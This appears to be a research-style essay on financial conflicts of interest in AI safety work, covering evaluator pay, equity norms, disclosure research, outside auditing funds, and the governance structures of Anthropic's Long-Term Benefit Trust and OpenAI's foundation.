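In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, but doesn't disclose how much it spends on this research. It has separately reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Safety's share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

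These figures are useful but hard to interpret. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety. Work that makes Claude follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, product development or both. The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to priorities. If Anthropic doubled the computing power for a large training run and kept the amount for its safety teams the same, safety's share would fall. Some safety research needs mostly people, so a company could take it seriously without using much computing power.

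Companies are also hard to compare because they have no shared definition of safety work. The best-known earlier figure comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team over four years. Because this was a share of a fixed amount, it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's share, though the percentage is more than three times as large. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal only 2% of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and about half a dozen people familiar with it told Fortune that year that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

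If Anthropic doubled the share of computing power it gives safety research from 6% to 12%, its other research would have 88% instead of 94%, a cut of about 6.4%. That would slow Anthropic slightly but would be unlikely to hand the lead to a less careful company, so the argument against a unilateral pause gives it little reason to refuse. A better reason would be that its safety researchers don't have enough good experiments to run on the extra chips. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing safety's share every quarter, along with how much computing power its safety teams requested and received.

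## Which arrangements would reduce the need to trust individuals?

An evaluator's honesty matters less if their pay doesn't depend on what the tests find. AI companies could set pay this way, and donors and lawmakers could have people outside the companies make some of the judgements. Each of these remedies removes some incentives but not others.

### Paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay cash instead of equity to everyone whose job includes warning about dangerous models. Without equity, our evaluator would lose nothing if the share price fell by 10%, compared with $830,000 now. Some bias would probably remain, because the evaluator would still work for the company.

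Some people thought the proposal would cost too much. One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for 1,000 people would cost about $600 million a year. Another commenter pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. If 50 of the 1,000 did, replacing their equity would cost about $30 million a year.

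Pay has risen since then, but Anthropic's revenue has risen much faster. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company was offering some senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August. UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero* later gave a range of $350,000 to $850,000. Employees also receive equity. If Anthropic grants as much stock as OpenAI did in 2025, an average of $1.5 million per person, replacing it for all 5,300 employees would cost about $8 billion a year, or 12% of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Replacing it for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million, or about 20 hours of revenue at that pace.

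Changing future pay doesn't affect the shares an evaluator already has. Buying out our evaluator's whole grant at the listing price would cost Anthropic about $8.2 million, and buying out 100 such grants would cost about $820 million. The company could set the buyout date in advance so that nobody could choose to cash in after seeing a bad test result. But if it paid cash for the unvested half in monthly installments, the evaluator would lose about $4.1 million by resigning or being fired. To remove that pressure too, the company would have to pay the balance to evaluators who leave.

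The strongest argument for keeping the shares is that a warning carries more weight from someone who loses by it. An evaluator with $8 million of stock can tell colleagues that stopping a release will hurt them all. Separate pay could also make evaluators look like rivals, whose warnings are easier to ignore. The reply was that a company should have its evaluators estimate the risk objectively and then do what it had already decided to do at that level of risk. On this view, the process is already broken if the decision depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. The person who had argued for shares agreed, but didn't expect companies to have such a process soon, and still favoured cash on balance.

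The disagreement is partly about whether warnings fail because evaluators don't raise them or because managers don't act on them. Suppose an evaluator paid in cash would raise the alarm about 80 of 100 dangerous models, and managers would act on 60% of those alarms, stopping 48 models. An evaluator with shares might raise only 65 alarms, but if managers acted on 75% of them, they would stop about 49. Nobody knows the real figures. Fixed rules about how managers must respond to an alarm would strengthen the case for paying evaluators in cash, because managers would have to act no matter who raised it. Those rules would also put more pressure on the evaluator, as Anthropic's old if-then commitments did, which makes it more important that the evaluator has no shares.

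People outside the company probably find a warning less convincing when the person giving it owns shares. The public often can't tell what would help an AI company's share price, and many people assume that talk of extinction is advertising.

Commenters suggested some more unusual kinds of pay. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until they turned out to be right, then give them an enormous prize. That would exclude anyone without other income, and a company that heeds a warning may never learn whether the warning was correct.

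A bigger gap in Scholl's proposal is that executives, who own far more shares than evaluators, usually make the final decision. An evaluator with no stake could write an accurate report that a chief executive with $20 billion of stock then interprets.

### Should safety staff refuse equity?

If companies won't offer cash in place of shares, safety staff could refuse the shares, and their colleagues could come to expect them to. Joe Carlsmith distinguished this from Scholl's proposal because refusing shares removes the same incentive at the employee's expense.

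Refusing equity would cost the employee a lot of money. If our evaluator had refused the grant in 2024, they would have turned down options on about $130,000 of stock, which would now be worth $8.2 million, and lost the chance to direct $2.1 million to charity through the donation match. Carlsmith guessed that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees kept their shares, depending on how much they eventually give and to whom. Someone who thinks AI safety charities badly need money might reasonably accept some bias in exchange for those donations.

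People also want money for their own security. The norm wouldn't limit the job to people with inherited wealth, since an evaluator would still earn $320,000 a year. But the same person could earn that salary plus perhaps $1.5 million a year in stock on a neighboring team. The safety job would mostly attract people who were already rich and people who felt most strongly about AI. Those with the strongest feelings might raise more false alarms, and managers might learn to discount their warnings.

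The norm makes more sense for a few people than for all safety staff. One commenter cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about Drake Thomas doing so, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where outsiders needed to see that he had no conflict of interest. A company could require whoever signs off a release to own no shares, and raise that person's salary to compensate. Doing this for 100 evaluators would cost the company less than a day's revenue, while without the raise each evaluator would lose millions.

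### Hiring people who care less about money

Anthropic also tries to hire people who would put safety ahead of their shares. Every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task, which is where the question about the stock falling to zero for safety reasons, first reported by Axios, comes up. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script, which may be why some applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue.

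Two former employees told Axios that this question wasn't always part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. According to a source, Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

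Candidates can easily rehearse an answer to a question they have read about online, and some already pay for mock interviews. Suppose that half of candidates would sincerely accept losing their shares, and that 95% of them give a good answer, as do 80% of the others after preparing. A good answer would raise the chance that a candidate is sincere only from 50% to 54%. A bad answer would lower it to 20%, but honest people may give bad answers too. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

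A sincere answer can also stop being true. Xataka's *En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías* notes that saying yes is easy in an interview and much harder once the shares are trading and OpenAI offers twice the pay. An evaluator who had no shares to lose at the interview may have several million dollars' worth three years into the job.

Anthropic could learn more about recruits by offering them a real choice between shares and a somewhat smaller amount of cash. Choosing cash would mean giving up some money, but it would be a poor test of character because some people would do it to avoid risk or buy a house. Whatever their reasons, evaluators who took the cash would have no shares to protect, so the arrangement would still remove the conflict of interest.

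### Selling shares, stepping aside and giving shares away

Recusal means leaving a decision to colleagues because of a personal stake in it. It works well when few colleagues share that stake. For example, plenty of people at OpenAI who own no part of Helion could judge a contract with the company. But recusal needs to start before anyone proposes the deal, and Altman recused himself only after he had suggested working with Helion.

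Recusal works much less well for shares in one's own employer. If everyone at Anthropic with a large stake withdrew from release decisions, hardly anyone with the relevant knowledge would remain.

Selling the shares avoids this problem because the evaluator can keep taking part. Divestment is a standard remedy in the US government, where the law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. Officials required to sell can get permission to postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. AI employees get no such tax break, and Anthropic's lock-up and trading plans make a quick sale difficult. The company could exempt evaluators from the lock-up if they committed to a sale date before testing began. A divestment rule would also need to cover shares in suppliers and competitors, although an evaluator has much less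 influence over their value.

A binding pledge can leave the evaluator hoping for a high share price on behalf of a charity. The charity could largely solve this by selling the shares as soon as it received them and investing the money elsewhere. Donors who expect the price to keep rising may object, since selling early might reduce the eventual donation, but waiting for a better price would preserve the conflict.

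Pledging shares also doesn't necessarily mean giving up their votes. Donors can't get their money back from donor-advised funds, but Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote about 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth some $380 million at the listing price, that belong to such funds.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosure requires little of a company, which may be why it is so common. In theory, people who know about an adviser's conflict of interest will discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

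Advisers who profited from high guesses gave inflated advice. When the guessers knew about this incentive, the advisers inflated their figures by roughly another $4 a jar. These guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who hadn't known about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

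An evaluator who begins a safety report by disclosing $8 million of shares might feel similarly free to be optimistic. Readers also wouldn't know how much to adjust for the shares. A stated 2% risk of serious harm might need to be read as 2.2% or as 6%.

Disclosure seems to work better when people can still avoid the conflict. In the later experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflicting incentive, and those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often. So a rule that evaluators must publish their holdings would do more good if the company also offered to pay them in cash instead. The coin experiments also involved strangers advising one another in a laboratory, while AI evaluators have a reputation to protect. Outsiders can sometimes check the evaluators' work, and can use disclosures to see which reports most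 need checking.

### Outside evaluators with their own money

An outside evaluator doesn't have to own shares in the company or work for it, but someone still has to pay for the evaluation. If the company chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator is in much the same position as Moore's auditors.

The best evidence that a different system can help comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when the rules changed for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors for this group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that other people might repeat their measurements. Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported pollution just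 below the legal limit when it was often higher. The new rules made their reports much more accurate, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool achieved by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot. Inspectors can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring it again. An evaluator of AI models would have more room to be lenient without getting caught, because two honest evaluators can disagree about what the same strange behaviour in a model means.

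AI companies could still pay into a similar pool. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone at its third-quarter pace. A regulator or an independent board would assign evaluators to companies, so evaluators would not have to please a company to get their next contract. The people who run the pool would need rules about their own holdings, and so would any foundation that added money to it.

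Independent funding wouldn't have solved METR's main problem, which was that companies could refuse it access. A fee would also need to come with a legal right to test the models. Companies could reasonably object that outsiders know less about a model than the people who built it. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company would help with that, but evaluators who spend years there may start to think like the company's staff. Moving them between companies every year or so would reduce that risk, but it would sacrifice some expertise and require more work to protect trade secrets.

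### Paying for lawyers

A legal defence fund pays for lawyers when someone who raises a safety concern is sued or threatened with a lawsuit. It makes existing legal protections for whistleblowers easier to use, but it doesn't change the law or replace lost shares.

Much of a legal fund's benefit might come from advice before anyone sues, for example on whether a company could enforce its exit agreements. If good advice took 20 hours per person at $1,000 an hour, a fund could help 100 people a year for $2 million. A single case that went to trial could cost as much.

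Critics of a company might use such a fund to reward people for attacking it. The risk is greatest if the fund pays only those who go public, since an unsure employee might then exaggerate a concern to qualify. A fund can largely avoid this by advising every departing employee who asks, including those who decide to sign and say nothing. It should also publish its donors' names, because the company's competitors would have an obvious reason to contribute.

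### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

The remedies so far mostly help people form or report an honest judgement, but someone with power also has to act on it. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors.

The trust holds a single special share with no economic value. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust's original design also entitled it to advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit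 Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

The trust doesn't fully control a majority of the board. It directly elects three of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders elect another three, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who can't join or leave without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders were expected to control, according to Boston 25 News. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

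Suppose the trustees want to stop a release and the founders want to go ahead. According to NDTV Profit, the trustees can't order the company to stop or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They have to work through directors. They can replace their own three directors until all three agree, but they need a fourth vote to win. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust loses 4–3 and can't remove that director without the committee's consent.

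Some of the directors have money at stake, even though the trustees who choose them don't. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board through the trust. According to Financial Express, he has 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Christopher Liddell, whom the trust also elected, was linked to a proposed $3 million purchase. He is one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. These stakes are small compared with the founders', and may be small compared with the two men's other wealth. But Anthropic could easily pay the trust's directors in cash and ask them not to buy shares.

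The trust may also lack expertise. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) complained that its two AI safety experts, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left. Christiano left to lead the US government's AI safety institute, and Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest. thezvi says the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. AI safety experts often have ties to AI companies, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule can leave a trust with independent members who have to rely on the company's explanations. The trust could reduce that dependence by hiring more technical staff of its own.

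The founders' special share protects them from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want faster releases. A single worried founder can't do much with it, because most of the founders must agree on how to use it. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of public shareholders, who bought their stock at least partly to make money. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days.

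Employees could in principle be another check. Their special shares give them votes on a few matters, and stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported before the listing that Anthropic wanted these votes to be decisive on certain questions. The votes depend mainly on how many shares each person has pledged to charity, so early employees get the most because they have more stock to pledge. They also have the largest fortunes at stake. One vote per employee would give newer staff more influence, though Amodei apparently trusts the motives of some newer staff less.

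Founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which could rescue the company if the trustees became incompetent or corrupt. But this also lets the people who would lose the most from a pause overrule trustees who would lose nothing. Anthropic could narrow this power by exempting decisions to delay a model on safety grounds.

Anthropic's public benefit fund gives nobody outside the company a say. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as an entity within the company that might make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly. The fund's 846.8 million shares carry no ordinary voting rights. Anthropic may dedicate more of its stock to the public good if its valuation reaches certain milestones. The fund would spread the benefits of Anthropic's success more widely, but it gives altruistic employees another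 reason to want a high share price.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI?

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal control than Anthropic's trust. The foundation appoints all the directors of the commercial company and can remove them. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

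These rules address the objection that the law lets directors of public benefit corporations balance safety against profit however they like. But when OpenAI restructured, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The foundation also has a very large stake in the company, as the table shows.

| Body | Main power | Who can block or overrule it | Money at stake |
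| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects three directors and nominates a fourth | The nominating committee can block the fourth; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | None through its share |
| Anthropic's founders | Have 50.1% of ordinary votes, enough to elect three directors | The other four directors, if they vote together | About $20 billion each |
| Anthropic's employees | Vote on a few special matters | They need the founders' support to overrule the trust | $44 million each on average, much less for most |
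| Anthropic's public benefit fund | None | Anthropic controls it | 846.8 million shares |
| OpenAI's foundation | Appoints and removes all directors; its safety committee can halt releases | State attorneys general can enforce its duties | An interest worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 |

The attorneys general have no shares in OpenAI, which makes them a useful outside check, but they could agree to weaken the rules. One expert told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the agreement because its structure was making it hard to go public at a good price. Fortune also described a Harvard Law School paper that favors Anthropic's model, even though at the time a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could have ended the trust.

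OpenAI's history shows that formal power may not be enough. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no duty to make money for shareholders, but they still gave in to pressure from investors and staff. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, at the time whether the same thing could happen there, and that he told them it couldn't. His answer would reassure an investor, but someone who hopes Anthropic's trust will one day overrule the founders would want to know why he was so sure.

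How a company pays its ordinary staff can therefore affect whether its board is able to act. If 700 employees expect to lose millions when the board pauses a model, they have a reason to threaten to leave, which gives the board a reason to give in. One of Scholl's commenters would have liked all technical and policy staff to go without equity. That would cost billions a year, but a company could start smaller by promising to compensate employees for part of what they lose in a safety pause.

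A chief executive could also make the board's power more credible without spending anything. One proposal is for Amodei to tell Anthropic's staff clearly that he wouldn't aggressively manoeuvre against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees shouldn't undermine them either. He could still break that promise, but much of his power in such a fight would come from employees' loyalty, and some who remembered the promise might not support him.
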